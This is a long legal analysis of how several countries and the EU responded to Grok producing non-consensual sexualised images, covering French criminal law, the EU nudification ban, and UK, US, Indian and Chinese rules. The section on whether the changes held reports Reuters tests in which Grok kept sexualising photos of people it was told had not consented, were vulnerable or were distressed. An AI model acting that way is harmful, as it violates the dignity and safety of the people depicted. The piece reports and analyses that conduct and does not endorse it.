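### The operator of an unlawful platform

The platform offence, Article 323-3-2 of the Penal Code, avoids some of these difficulties because it concerns how a company runs its service. One version applies to platforms, such as dark web markets, that admit only users who hide their connection. Another applies to a platform that knowingly lets users transact unlawfully and also breaches duties to preserve certain data, or duties in the Digital Services Act on transparency reports, handling notices and reporting suspected crimes (Mullenex, 2026, *Article 323-3-2 of the French Criminal Code and applicability to online platforms*).

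A company that ignores notices could therefore breach its duty to handle them and also create evidence that it knew of the trade. The offence still requires the company to act "knowingly", but a prosecutor may be able to prove that it knew of the trade without identifying who at the company knew of each sale.

The word "transact" is hard to apply to Grok. It easily describes users selling each other drugs or abuse images, but it fits less naturally when the company's own account posts a free picture in reply to a user. The prosecutors could argue, though, that X was supplying a service for money once it restricted image generation to subscribers. Standalone Grok may fall outside the offence altogether, because a chatbot used in private may have none of these Digital Services Act duties to breach.

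Telegram is a more obvious target than X. Criminal markets flourished on Telegram, whereas X does enforce its rules, if imperfectly (Uren (2026), in *Musk Snubs French Authorities*). According to Noude, prosecutors from the same Paris unit led the investigation in which Telegram's founder, Pavel Durov, was arrested in August 2024, after the company had ignored official requests. Durov received preliminary charges for allegedly allowing crimes on the platform. The manager of Coco, a French website that closed in 2024, is accused of complicity in spreading child pornography (Petrequin (2026), in *French prosecutors summon Elon Musk over X’s alleged “complicity*).

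*La justice française repart à l'offensive contre Elon Musk et X* (Godard, 2026) relays unconfirmed reports that French magistrates might stop treating X as a host and treat it as a co-author of its users' offences. French law punishes accomplices as severely as authors, so the change would matter mainly because X would lose a host's protection. That would be drastic for ordinary posts and unnecessary for pictures that xAI's system made.

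### A political case?

X says that prosecutors are distorting French law to restrict free speech. The US Justice Department took a similar view when it refused to help the investigation. It accused France of using criminal law to "regulate a public square for the free expression of ideas and opinions", according to a letter that the *Wall Street Journal* saw and Uren quotes. Broad cybercrime offences make selective prosecution easier. Legislators created the French offence of falsifying a data processing system in the 1980s, mainly with hackers in mind. Applying it to a company that adjusts its own recommendation algorithm stretches it considerably, and prosecutors who can do that can choose whom to charge from almost all large platforms.

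The Paris prosecutors replied that the constitution guarantees the separation of powers and the independence of the judiciary, according to CP24's *Paris prosecutors reject accusation in rift with Musk over X probe* (2026). That reply is stronger now than it was in April because investigating judges took over the case in May. French prosecutors belong to a hierarchy under the justice minister, but the judges are independent and can refuse to place Musk under formal investigation. The unit has also investigated Telegram, Coco and TikTok, which do not share X's politics, and this also counts against the accusation.

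The objection is strong against the algorithm charges but weak against the image charges, because laws against distributing sexual images of children are neither vague nor unique to France. The United States has them too. By keeping both sets of accusations in one case, the prosecutors have made it easier for X to present the whole case as political. They also described the February interviews as part of a "constructive" effort to make X comply with French law, which sounds more like a regulator than a prosecutor describing a suspect.

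The American refusal may damage the case more than any legal argument, because the proof of who at xAI knew what, and when, is probably in messages and logs held in the United States. A search of X's Paris offices may not have found them.

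## What do laws written for AI add?

Laws written for AI mainly let regulators act against a tool before anyone has shared a harmful picture, and sometimes before anyone has made one. The clearest example is the European Union's ban on nudification tools, which took effect on 2 December 2026 and prohibits offering an image generator without adequate safeguards. Britain, the United States, India and China have adopted narrower rules. Older laws already prohibited much of the same conduct, so in places the new ones add only clarity or heavier penalties.

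| New law | What older law already covered | What the new law adds |
|---|---|---|
| EU ban on nudification tools | The spread of fake nudes on large platforms, and companies' use of people's photographs | The tool itself, and a duty to have safeguards before offering it |
| UK offences of creating or requesting an intimate image | Sharing the image | Making it without sharing it |
| UK offence for tools made to produce CSAM | Making and possessing the images | The tool itself |
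| US Take It Down Act | Publishing intimate images, under most states' laws | A 48-hour deadline for removal, and a federal offence |
| India's rules on synthetic content | Removing altered intimate images within 24 hours | Shorter deadlines, and duties for companies that offer generators |
| China's measures on companion services | Selling obscene chats | Duties about dependence and distress in private chats |

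### Two European bans

The EU's AI Act of 2024 bans certain practices, such as social scoring. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added two more bans. One covers AI systems that generate or manipulate realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's "intimate parts", or of that person in sexually explicit activities. It applies unless the person has given "freely-given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit consent". The other covers systems that generate CSAM, including wholly synthetic material, so unlike Japan's child pornography law, it does not depend on finding a real child.

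The European Commission's November 2025 proposal to amend the AI Act included neither ban. The Council, which represents the member states, and the Parliament each added one in early 2026, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Michael McNamara, one of the MEPs who led the Parliament's work, said there was "perceived to be a lacuna in the law" (Euronews, 2026).

The legal gap that the ban on nudification tools fills can fairly be called "perceived", because data protection law already restricted what a company could do with a woman's photograph, and Italy's regulator had used it against the nudification service Clothoff. AlgorithmWatch's *Perspectives on Article 5 AI Omnibus* (2026) makes a better case for the ban by arguing that laws like the Digital Services Act (DSA) mainly address how nudified pictures spread.

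The ban would not cover many of the pictures that caused the scandal. The regulation's recitals, the explanations that precede its articles, limit intimate parts to the genitals, pubic area, anus, exposed buttocks and exposed female breasts. They expressly exclude realistic, partly nude pictures that show none of these. The ban therefore doesn't protect a woman whom Grok depicts in an ordinary bikini, though data protection law may. Legislators had some reason for this limit, because a ban on pictures of any revealing clothing could also cover an app for trying on swimwear.

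### Selling a tool without safeguards

A provider can break either ban in two ways. The simpler way is to offer a system whose intended purpose is to make the forbidden material, as nudification sites do when they advertise that they can undress people in photographs.

The second applies to general-purpose systems. A provider breaks the ban if the system's design, training or features make such material a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" without significant technical modification, and the system lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. According to *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will* (Köver, 2026), this covers ordinary image generators and chatbots too, but the ban then affects only the part of the system that produces the forbidden material. Grok in early January would probably have failed this test wherever it produced actual nudity, because users only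 had to type a short request.

This wording avoids most of the difficulties that regulators and prosecutors had with older statutes. The ban applies whether the user or the company is the author, and whether or not anyone shares the picture. It therefore applies equally to standalone Grok and the @Grok account, which Ofcom could not say about its own powers. A regulator also needs to prove only foreseeability, while the Paris prosecutors must prove for most of their charges that someone at the company knew about the pictures.

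The EU ban also covers developers who start with a model that never had safety limits. The Yuyao ruling in China left that case open, because the court blamed the developers for breaking through a model's limits.

Models that anyone can download are harder to regulate because their developers cannot watch what people do with them. Köver reports that AlgorithmWatch warned against making these developers liable for every conceivable misuse. The final text partly addresses that concern. What counts as a reasonable safeguard depends on how the developer released the system, and someone who strips the safeguards from an open model is responsible for the altered version.

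The Next Web argues that bans on nudification apps don't reach the underlying models. Its example is Hugging Face, a site where people share models and small web apps that run them. AI Forensics found that only 3 per cent of the apps it audited there moderated their own output. The objection is only partly right about the EU ban, which covers any "AI system" and not just named, downloadable products. A web app that undresses the person in an uploaded photograph is such a system even if nobody markets it for that purpose. A model file on its own is different, because the AI Act distinguishes models from the systems that people build with them.

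### The man with the phone

Stanciuc (2026), in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, writes that the ban also covers anyone who uses an app to make such pictures. That is probably too broad, because the ban on use applies to a "deployer" who acts for that purpose, and the AI Act's definition of a deployer excludes people who use AI for a personal, non-professional activity. A man who makes a fake nude of a colleague and keeps it on his phone would seem to fall outside the ban, just as he may fall outside the GDPR. The ban does cover someone who makes such pictures to sell them.

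National criminal law, which varies by country, therefore mostly governs private users. A 2024 EU directive on violence against women requires member states to punish people who make and publicly share sexual deepfakes, but not people who only make them. Member states have until June 2027 to put the directive into national law.

### How good must the safeguards be?

In March, Seck and Maier (2026), in *EU Moves to Regulate AI Nudification, But Key Challenges Remain*, criticised the proposals for giving too little detail about what they required. The final text is more specific. It suggests cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering prompts and outputs, detecting abuse and letting people report it. Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent prohibited material or "sufficiently reduce" its likelihood.

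The most important question still open is whether an imperfect filter satisfies the law. No image generator refuses every forbidden request, and Köver notes that people can get around the filters at OpenAI and Google. A filter that stops 99 per cent of attempts would let through 1,000 pictures in 100,000 attempts. The recital's phrase "sufficiently reduce" suggests that this might be acceptable. But the article, which has more legal weight, requires safeguards that "reliably prevent" the material, and a victim shown in one of those pictures would reasonably say that the filter had failed to meet that standard.

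The standard also changes over time, so a provider that changes nothing can fall behind the state of the art if competitors develop better filters. This is sensible for a technology that improves every few months, and legislators don't have to name methods that will soon be out of date. But a company cannot tell from the article alone whether it complies.

The ban already applies, but the Commission is consulting until 8 January 2027 on draft guidelines for interpreting it, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026). This does not excuse a site that advertises fake nudes. A company with a general image generator and imperfect filters has a better case that it was not given fair notice, and a regulator should tell it what its filters lack before fining it.

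### Who enforces the ban

The maximum fine is €35 million or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*), so a nudification business with a turnover of €2 million would pay at most €140,000. Small operators run many of these sites, and an order to take the system off the market would worry them more than the fine.

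National authorities are the main enforcers, according to Kitson (2026), in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*. In Germany this is the Bundesnetzagentur, the federal network regulator. National enforcement covers most nudification sites but not Grok. The amended AI Act gives the AI Office, part of the European Commission, exclusive power over a system if the same group of companies developed both the system and its underlying general-purpose model, or if the system is built into a very large online platform. Grok on X meets both conditions, and standalone Grok meets the first.

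NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI 'nudification' but apps still online* (2026) predicts that Ireland's AI Office will play a leading role in enforcement because Google and Meta have their European headquarters there. But when those companies build a chatbot on their own models, the Commission's AI Office is in charge. Deciding in advance which office is responsible should help avoid disputes like the one in which Italy's data protection authority lost its fine against OpenAI.

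The AI Office can inspect a company's premises, impose daily penalties and order the company to give it access to a system. It can also make a company's promises binding and close the case, much as Italy's competition authority did with DeepSeek. If a national authority suspects a problem with a system that only the AI Office may regulate, it can ask the AI Office to step in. The AI Office then has up to four months to say whether it will, though a chatbot can post millions of images in days.

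The AI Office cannot punish X or xAI for those images, because the ban did not yet apply. The Commission's existing case about them is under the DSA. Under the regulation, officials may use information gathered under one of these laws to enforce the other only if the company agrees. For AI built into a large platform, the regulation also requires officials to examine the platform's DSA risk assessment first. X's reports left Grok out, so they would give officials very little information about it.

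### The first day

*The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* (Mantzarlis, 2026) found that on the morning the ban took effect, people in Germany and Italy could still open nine of the ten most-visited nudification websites. The sites had received 6.3 million visits from the EU in October and more than 38 million worldwide. NewsIreland.EU reports that the one site that appeared to be down was governed by Estonian law. This could mean that an operator that European regulators could easily reach took the ban more seriously, but one site is not much evidence.

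A site that is still online could in theory be complying with the law if it has good safeguards. Mantzarlis tested this by uploading a realistic AI-generated picture of a person to ten sites. None rejected the picture for its content, eight began undressing it without payment, and six showed a nude result for free. He used an invented person to avoid undressing a real one without consent, but this weakens the test because the ban protects only identifiable people.

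The sites mostly ask users to tick a box confirming that the person in the photograph has agreed. Under the regulation's recitals, a system intended for nude pictures should reliably collect the depicted person's consent and be able to demonstrate it. A box ticked by the uploader doesn't reliably collect or demonstrate that person's consent.

Mantzarlis suggests that regulators test the sites with real photographs donated for the purpose. If a site generates a nude image of a volunteer without contacting her, that is fairly conclusive evidence that it has no working check on consent, and the test harms nobody. Testing for CSAM is harder, and the regulation permits it only where national law gives the testers a defence.

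One day is too short to judge a ban, though the companies had known its text since July. Some authorities were not ready either. Austria's Green party said the country had not yet named one to enforce the ban (Grüne, 2026).

The Commission's most visible action that day used the older law, the DSA. It asked Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta to explain how nudification apps reach people through their services, Stanciuc reports. The DSA is useful here because app stores and search engines can lead people to a tool without providing it. Mantzarlis found that the nudification sites also relied on Cloudflare and Google to operate, and that at least two sent photographs to a model labelled as Qwen, which the Chinese company Alibaba has released for anyone to download.

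### Britain's offence of making

Sharing a realistic fake nude without consent was already a crime in Britain before the Grok scandal. Since 6 February 2026, it has also been a crime to intentionally create such a picture of an adult who does not consent, unless the creator reasonably believes that the adult does. Requesting one is a separate offence, even if nobody makes it. Prosecutors should therefore seldom have to settle whether someone who types a prompt has made the picture or has asked an AI tool to make it.

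These offences cover the man with the picture on his phone, whom the EU ban seems not to cover. British law also treats breasts, buttocks or genitals as exposed if only underwear covers them, though a bikini is harder to classify. It can therefore apply to some pictures that the EU ban leaves out.

Making and possessing CSAM were already crimes. The government's crime and policing legislation adds an offence of making, adapting, possessing or supplying an AI tool designed to produce it, with a maximum sentence of five years. A prosecutor using this offence would not have to argue that a model "contains" illegal pictures. The offence covers only tools made or adapted for this purpose, so it does not cover a general image generator with weak filters, though the EU's ban may.

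Ministers have also promised to ban nudification tools and to bring AI chatbots within the scope of regulation, according to Digital Watch. The Next Web reports that the government plans to ban the tools by the end of the year. The chatbot plan is the more important addition because it would close the Online Safety Act's gap around private chats and put a duty on the provider.

Ministers also plan to issue guidance requiring internet providers to block sites that refuse to comply and are beyond the Act's reach. At present, Ofcom must persuade a court first. Depending on how they write the guidance, it could bring Britain closer to the Malaysian approach, with the same speed and the same worries about who checks decisions to block.

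### Forty-eight hours in America

The Take It Down Act, which became law in the United States on 19 May 2025, makes it a federal crime to knowingly publish an intimate image of an identifiable person without consent, including a "digital forgery" that a reasonable person could not tell from a real picture. Most states already punished publishing real intimate images, and many had extended their laws to fake ones. This part of the Act mainly adds clarity, since judges no longer have to decide whether a word like "photograph" in an older law covers a computer-generated image.

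The main addition is the deadline. Since 19 May 2026, platforms have had to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person it shows, and to make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission enforces this duty in the same way as its rules against unfair and deceptive practices. The duty applies regardless of who posted the image. If @Grok publishes a nude version of a woman's holiday photograph and she makes a valid request, X must remove it whether the user or xAI is considered its creator.

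The Act does not punish a person who makes a fake nude and shows it to nobody. The removal duty mainly covers services that provide a forum for users' content, so it would not usually apply to a standalone chatbot. The Act's definition of an intimate image, like the EU's, excludes ordinary bikini pictures. The Act also gives people who post lawful pictures no procedure for contesting a removal.

*Targeted and Ignored* (Shultz, Heumann and colleagues, 2026) reports that American and British rules now require removal within 48 hours, while EU law sets no fixed deadline. It adds that a deadline alone would not help much, because the time starts only when a victim finds the picture and reports it, and most of the harm occurs on small sites, often based abroad.

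These laws may also miss pages that link to nudification tools. Shultz and colleagues searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament and found 50 who appeared in deepfake pornography or had some association with it, including about one in six of the women. Manipulated sexual pictures of only eight, all women, were online at the time. Another 22 members appeared on "gateway" pages, which put a link to a nudification tool beside the politician's biography or official portrait. Such a page may contain no intimate picture for a platform to remove within 48 hours. The EU ban covers the linked tool, but probably not the page. Shultz and colleagues want the law to cover gateway pages as well.

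### India's generators and China's companions

India amended its rules for online intermediaries in February 2026, a month after its dispute with X. The old rules already required a platform to remove an intimate image within 24 hours of a complaint, and expressly included "artificially morphed" images. The amendment cut this deadline to two hours, and cut the deadline for obeying a removal order from a court or the government from 36 hours to three. These changes mostly make existing duties stricter. Two hours leaves little time to check a complaint, so a cautious platform may remove whatever people complain about.

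Companies that offer generators have newer duties. They must take reasonable technical measures to stop users from making unlawful synthetic content, such as CSAM and non-consensual intimate images, and must label lawful synthetic content. This is close to the European safeguard duty. The rules address these companies as intermediaries, which suggests that a company can generate a picture and still be an intermediary. xAI could cite this against the argument that Grok "modifies" content and so loses its safe harbour. But rules cannot override the Act of Parliament under which ministers make them, so the argument remains open.

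The AI Act also requires labelling. Since 2 December, providers of generative systems that were already on the European market have had to mark their output in machine-readable form. These marks could help a platform recognise a synthetic nude at upload, but not if the person who made it used an open model and removed the mark.

China's measures on human-like companion services, in force since 15 July 2026, require providers to make clear that the user is talking to an AI, to guard against emotional dependence and to respond when a user seems to be at risk of suicide. The obscenity offence that the Alien Chat developers committed does not apply to a companion that encourages a lonely user to depend on it but never mentions sex.

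The duties in the Chinese measures apply to private conversations and to lawful text. The EU's new bans and the Take It Down Act do not cover text, and Britain's Online Safety Act covers private chats only in part. The Chinese measures impose duties before harm occurs in the kind of conversation that led Megan Garcia to sue Character Technologies after her son's death.

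## Is acting fast under old law worth the loss of rules written for AI?

Britain, India and the European Union all acted quickly against Grok and also wrote rules for AI in 2026, so governments did not have to choose between the two. The quick action was worth taking, but it achieved less than one might infer from the dates. Grok's public account stopped producing images of undressed women on the scale of early January, but no single regulator can take credit for that, and people could still get sexualised pictures from the chatbot afterwards.

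### From first contact to decision

The table shows the number of days from each authority's first formal contact with X about Grok to the first legally binding measure. It includes the EU's ban on nudification tools for comparison.

| Authority and law | First formal contact | First binding measure | Days between | Final decision by 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesia, blocking power | 10 January | 10 January, block on Grok | 0 | None known on X's conduct; access began to return on 1 February |
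| Malaysia, blocking power | 3 January | 11 January, block on Grok | 8 | None known on X's conduct; access returned on 23 January |
| UK, Online Safety Act | 5 January | About 19 January, demands for information | About 14 | None after 334 days |
| EU, Digital Services Act (DSA) | 8 January | 8 January, order to keep documents | 0 | None after 331 days |
| EU, AI Act ban | Not applicable | 2 December, ban takes effect | 328, counted from 8 January | None known |

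These measures imposed very different duties on different companies. Indonesia and Malaysia gave orders to their own internet access providers, which had done nothing wrong. Ofcom sent X legally binding requests for information in the week after opening its investigation, and the European Commission told X to preserve evidence. Neither regulator is known to have ordered X to change Grok.

The age of a statute does not explain how fast officials can use it. The British and European cases have been slow, though they also rest on laws passed before the scandal. Officials can block a service without finding that the company broke the law, whereas Ofcom needs such a finding before it can fine anyone. Ofcom defends its slower procedure as the way to reach decisions that "stick", but a three-week block will seldom have to survive an appeal.

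Regulators can use old law to reach a finding within a year. Canada's Privacy Commissioner has already published findings on X and xAI under a privacy act from 2000.

The EU's new ban took effect unusually quickly, before the Commission had reached even a preliminary finding on Grok under the DSA. But the ban was added to a bill that the Commission had already proposed in November 2025 for other purposes. The original AI Act took more than three years from proposal to adoption, which is a better guide to how long a new statute takes when no suitable bill is pending.

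### What X and xAI changed

Warnings alone did not stop the pictures. French ministers reported the content to prosecutors on 2 January, but on 6 January Fortune (2026) found that Grok still carried out requests such as "put her in a transparent bikini".

On 9 January X limited image editing to paying users. This reduced the number of people who could use the tool on X, but according to the timeline in Futurism (2026), subscribers could still use it to undress people in images, and Grok's website still produced graphic non-consensual pictures for free.

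X made a more serious change on 14 January, when it announced restrictions meant to stop Grok from undressing real people (Kapoor, 2026, *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok*). According to City AM's *Liz Kendall welcomes X’s Grok changes as Ofcom probe continues*, X restricted edits that put real people into revealing clothing, kept image generation limited to subscribers and geoblocked some functions in places where the content is illegal. X did not name those places. PBS reported that same week that the standalone Grok Imagine app was still generating explicit images.

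A geoblock is an odd way to protect the person in a photograph, because it depends on where the user is. If a woman lives in a country with a strict law, a geoblock there doesn't stop a man in a country without such a law from using AI to undress her in a photo.

### Whether the changes held

Reuters ran the most informative early test, described in The Independent's *Grok generates sexualised images even when told subjects don’t consent*. Nine reporters in the United States and Britain, six men and three women, gave Grok photographs of themselves and one another, all clothed. They invented stories about friends, colleagues or strangers who had not consented, and asked for sexually provocative or humiliating versions of the photographs.

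Between 14 and 16 January, Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests. In 31 of those 45, the reporters told it that the person was particularly vulnerable, and in 17 they said they would use the picture to degrade the person. One reporter wrote that a shy colleague had been abused as a child and did not consent to the pictures. Grok returned two pictures of the man in a small bikini, and made more after the reporter wrote that the colleague had seen them and was crying.

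Reuters repeated the test on 27 and 28 January, and Grok complied with 29 of 43 requests, or 67 per cent, down from 82 per cent in the first round. Reuters could not tell whether X had changed something, and the samples are too small to show whether it had. If nothing had changed and the prompts in both rounds were equally difficult, a gap that large would occur by chance about one time in ten.

The reporters did not ask for full nudity or sexual acts, so their results are weak evidence of whether Grok was still making pictures that laws such as the American Take It Down Act forbid. They are better evidence of whether X kept its own promise about revealing clothing. The reporters also made their requests directly to the chatbot, but Grok's public account had stopped producing sexualised pictures on the earlier scale.

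Social Media Today offers a partial excuse for xAI, which is that no company can block every request for a forbidden picture because people can phrase requests in endless ways. The excuse holds for users who disguise what they want, and Engadget's *Grok, which maybe stopped undressing women without their consent, still undresses men* likewise reports that creative prompting got around the new limits. But the Reuters reporters disguised very little, and ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama refused every identical or nearly identical request, so it was technically possible to refuse these requests in January 2026.

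Later evidence is less exact. Fontana and colleagues found that the pictures had not disappeared by February and March. In June the magazine *Wired* reviewed hundreds of public links to pictures and videos made with Grok Imagine. Dozens led to sexualised material, some of it made without the subject's consent, and users had recently shared some of the links on X. xAI removed the links the reporters found, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026).

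We can't calculate a failure rate from *Wired*'s numbers, because nobody knows how many requests Grok refused. A working link shows only that xAI was still hosting a picture, which a user may have made much earlier. But hosting is easier to fix than generation, since xAI could search its own servers without waiting for a reporter to contact it.

In September the *New York Times* and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection examined child abuse material on X. Summaries of their work disagree about Grok. *X continues to host CSAM content* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that Grok was still generating banned content. The Hungarian site PCWPlus wrote in *Bármit is mond Elon Musk, az X-re átnevezett Twitteren még mindig vannak* that X had restricted Grok more tightly but was now failing to control its users. Both say the material was still on X.

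Ofcom's October update does not settle whether Grok still undresses people, because it reported a flaw in X's age checks but no results from Ofcom's own tests of Grok. The News International's report on the update said Reuters had found Grok ignoring a lack of consent, but this appears to refer to the January test, not a new finding by Ofcom.

### Why nobody can claim the credit

Liz Kendall, Britain's technology secretary, said in January that the Online Safety Act had given the government "the tools to hold X to account in recent days", according to City AM. Social Media Today gives more weight to threatened bans of X and the Grok app in various countries. Both explanations are plausible and consistent with the dates.

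X introduced its paywall on 9 January, about a week after the French and Indian complaints and a day after the Commission's order to keep documents. X sent its second answer to Malaysia that same day, which was also Ofcom's deadline for a reply. By 14 January, two countries had blocked Grok, Ofcom had opened an investigation, and the story had been in the news worldwide for nearly two weeks. Embarrassment might have led X to make the same changes even if no regulator had acted.

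Some press accounts also exaggerated the pressure. Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked Grok, but Futurism and Engadget both wrote that the countries had banned X, which would have been a much larger loss for the companies.

The changes themselves offer a weak clue. X geoblocked functions where local law prohibited the content, which suggests that legal risk mattered to it. But that risk came from many countries' statutes, including those of countries whose regulators had done nothing. Internal messages could show what the companies were worried about, and the French investigation or the American lawsuits may eventually make some of them public.

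The reason a company acted is much clearer where someone had complained about a specific fault. X repaired its age checks immediately after Ofcom raised the flaw, and xAI removed the links after *Wired* found them. Neither response required a formal decision.

### The law of the horse

American lawyers argued about a similar choice for the internet in the 1990s. In *Cyberspace and the Law of the Horse* (1996), Frank Easterbrook, a federal appeals judge, compared a course on internet law to a course on the law of the horse. Many court cases involve horses, because people sell them, race them and get kicked by them. Easterbrook argued that someone who studied only those cases would understand less than someone who learned the general law of contracts, property and injuries and applied it to horses.

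Easterbrook also distrusted new rules because legislators understand fast-changing technology poorly. He preferred to make existing rules clear, create property rights where there were none, and make it easier for people to bargain.

Much of what happened with generative AI supports him. Canada's general definition of personal information covered a fake nude without amendment, and the 1991 robocall law covered a cloned voice. Specialists have also been poor at predicting what rules they would need. The European Commission left nudification tools out of its proposal to amend the AI Act about a month before the Grok scandal began.

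His preference for bargaining helps much less. When a stranger alters a woman's holiday photograph, she has had no chance to negotiate with him and may have no contract with xAI. She finds out after the picture is public.

Lawrence Lessig, then a law professor at Harvard, replied in *The Law of the Horse* (1999) that people could learn something general from the internet. He described four constraints on what people do: law, social norms, markets and architecture, meaning the way a place is built. On the internet, the architecture is software. A shopkeeper can usually see that a customer is a child, but the operator of a 1990s website could not, so the same rule about selling pornography worked differently in shops and online. Lawmakers could respond by changing the rule or by making companies change the software.

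The "Edit Image" button illustrates his point. In December 2025, X's software made it easier to alter a stranger's photograph and publish the result, though no law on intimate images became weaker that month. A law that punishes only the user leaves the button in place, while the EU's duty to build in safeguards applies to the software.

Lessig also warned that governments can hide their role when they regulate through software, because people notice only that a product refuses to do something. xAI's promise to keep all pornography out of Grok in the Philippines carries that risk, because no legislature debated the restriction.

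Easterbrook's side still has a good answer, because general law can regulate software too. Product liability law covers badly designed machines, and the EU's data protection regulation requires companies to build privacy into their services. Lessig gives a strong reason to regulate how a generator is built, but that reason does not require a statute that mentions AI.

*Recurring Dilemmas* (2007), by the Australian legal scholar Lyria Bennett Moses, offers a more practical way to decide. It divides the familiar complaint that law lags behind technology into four problems. A technology may enable conduct that needs its own rule, it may be uncertain how an existing rule applies, a rule may cover too much or too little in the new circumstances, or the technology may have made a rule obsolete.

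Only some of these problems need a legislature. Courts and regulators can settle what an unclear rule means, as the FCC did when it read "artificial voice" to include AI-generated voices, but they cannot properly extend a rule that covers too little. Ofcom has no power over most pictures made in a private chat with Grok, and no fair reading of "user-to-user service" would give it that power. China's sentencing thresholds are based on the number of obscene items, so they look nearly obsolete when a machine can make thousands in an afternoon.

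In *How to Think About Law, Regulation and Technology* (2013), Bennett Moses added that technology is usually a poor target for a rule, even when technological change is the reason for writing one. The EU's new ban applies to AI systems, so it does not cover a fake nude that someone makes by hand in ordinary photo software. Britain's new offence of creating an intimate image depends on what the picture shows and whether the person consented, regardless of the software. The best defence of the EU's approach is that it regulates the companies offering the tools, and AI made those tools cheap enough to produce pictures by the million.

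### The price of waiting

The case for speed is strongest when harm accumulates every day, because deleting a picture later doesn't make the people who saw it forget it. The cautious estimate by Conger and colleagues implies about 200,000 sexualised pictures of women a day in early January. The Center for Countering Digital Hate put the rate at 190 sexualised pictures a minute, or roughly 270,000 a day.

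These numbers justify quick action only if it stops the pictures. The blocks mostly did not, because they left the @Grok account running. Malaysia went from first notice to block in eight days, which is quick for a government, but the block targeted the part of Grok that produced fewer of the public pictures.

A quick order to switch off the editing button would have been much more useful, and a regulator may not need an AI statute to issue one. The DSA lets the Commission order interim measures in urgent cases before it finishes an investigation. No such order about Grok has become public. Italy's data protection authority used an urgent order against the nudification service Clothoff in 2025. Such powers let regulators act quickly against a reasonably precise target, and regulators probably use them too rarely.

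Trajano defends the blocking countries by arguing that meaningful regulation doesn't have to wait for a comprehensive framework. She is right that waiting would have been worse than using the powers these countries had. But she warns that separate national bans could drive harmful content to less regulated places and leave people unprotected where safeguards are weakest. She wants governments to require risk assessments and safer design of image tools, which a block alone cannot do.

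Another argument for old law is that courts improve it case by case, whereas a detailed new statute may be out of date before anyone enforces it. But the burden of that process falls on defendants. In the Alien Chat prosecution, they learned what "making" and "disseminating" meant for a chatbot by being convicted. This problem is less serious when a regulator can explain its reading of the law before it imposes a penalty. New statutes can also be written to stay current longer, as the EU tried to do by tying its safeguards to the state of the art.

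### What a better-fitting rule would fix

A rule written for AI can give a regulator the remedy it needs. The Southeast Asian blocks also cut off harmless uses of Grok. An order to xAI under a safeguard duty could have left those uses available. But a government that cannot make a foreign company obey may still end up blocking it, even if the law is carefully written.

Tailored rules can also apply before a picture exists, but the Online Safety Act shows that an early duty is not enough. X has had to assess the risk of illegal content since March 2025. In February 2026, Ofcom's *Freedom of Information request* (2026) confirmed that Ofcom had issued no contravention notices to X or xAI and had not penalised X over its risk assessment. A company must complete the assessment but does not have to submit it unless Ofcom formally asks. Ofcom refused to disclose whether X had done so. A regulator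 that reads the assessment only after a scandal loses most of the benefit of requiring it beforehand, and it could fix much of this by asking for assessments more often.

The argument about political abuse is harder to use in favour of new law. Officials can turn broad old powers against speech they dislike, as they did in Turkey and Missouri, but a new statute with vague words and no independent check would be just as easy to abuse. It might be more dangerous, because the power would be designed for AI systems from the start. Giving a judge the power to refuse an official's order protects people better than replacing an old statute with a new one.

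### New rules or more enforcement

Vergnolle would rather see Europe enforce its existing rules than add new ones. She thinks Grok lacked safeguards because the companies removed them or never built them, for the sake of speed, "edginess" and market value. If she is right, a lack of guidance was not the problem, and another unenforced rule would hardly change the companies' behaviour.

She also sees the Grok case as relatively easy for regulators, because child abuse images are more clearly illegal than most content. If the Commission cannot succeed here, it will have more trouble with disinformation or addictive design. It faces pressure from the US government to enforce the DSA less, and the new ban does not remove that pressure.

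A new rule can still make enforcement easier by reducing what officials have to prove. Under the DSA, the Commission has to show that Grok belonged in X's risk assessment and that X's assessment or precautions were inadequate. Under the ban, it can ask whether fake nudes were a foreseeable result and whether the safeguards were good enough. That helps against large companies, but most of the nudification sites that Mantzarlis checked stayed open on the ban's first morning, so Vergnolle's worry applies to the ban as well.

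Ofcom's dealings with X over other content suggest what firmer use of existing law might look like. In May it accepted commitments from X on illegal hate and terrorist material, according to Digital Policy Alert. X agreed to targets for reviewing reports faster, and the first quarterly figures, in October, showed that it had met them. Faster reviews were not enough, because Ofcom was still concerned about how effectively X removed the material, but outsiders could see what X had promised and whether it had done it.

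The promises about Grok were much harder to check. Malaysia lifted its block based on "initial confirmations", and X's January announcement gave no known target for how many forbidden requests Grok should refuse. A regulator could have asked for that figure, set a minimum and repeated the Reuters test every month with volunteers' photographs.

### Whether old law delays new law

Enforcement under existing law and new rules can work closely together, as they did in Britain. Parliament had already passed an offence of creating an intimate image, and ministers brought it into force 32 days after Ofcom first contacted X. India threatened X's safe harbour in January and amended its rules for intermediaries in February. In the United States, state attorneys general relied on consumer law while Minnesota adopted a ban on nudification tools.

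Quick action could still reduce the pressure to legislate, because a minister who has obtained a promise from X can tell voters that the existing law works. Kendall came close to making that argument when praising the Online Safety Act. About three weeks later, Ofcom announced that it could not investigate standalone Grok for making illegal images, and that any change to its powers was up to the government and Parliament. By trying to use the Act, Ofcom had found a specific gap for legislators to close.

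Ofcom's investigation should not get the credit for the government's plans for chatbots, however. The technology secretary had already told MPs on 3 December 2025 that the government would look at how to regulate them. India's rules also came so soon after its notice to X that officials had probably been preparing them for some time. In the EU, the scandal probably did more than the DSA case to persuade the Council and the Parliament to add a nudification ban, but the open case clearly did not convince them that a ban was unnecessary.

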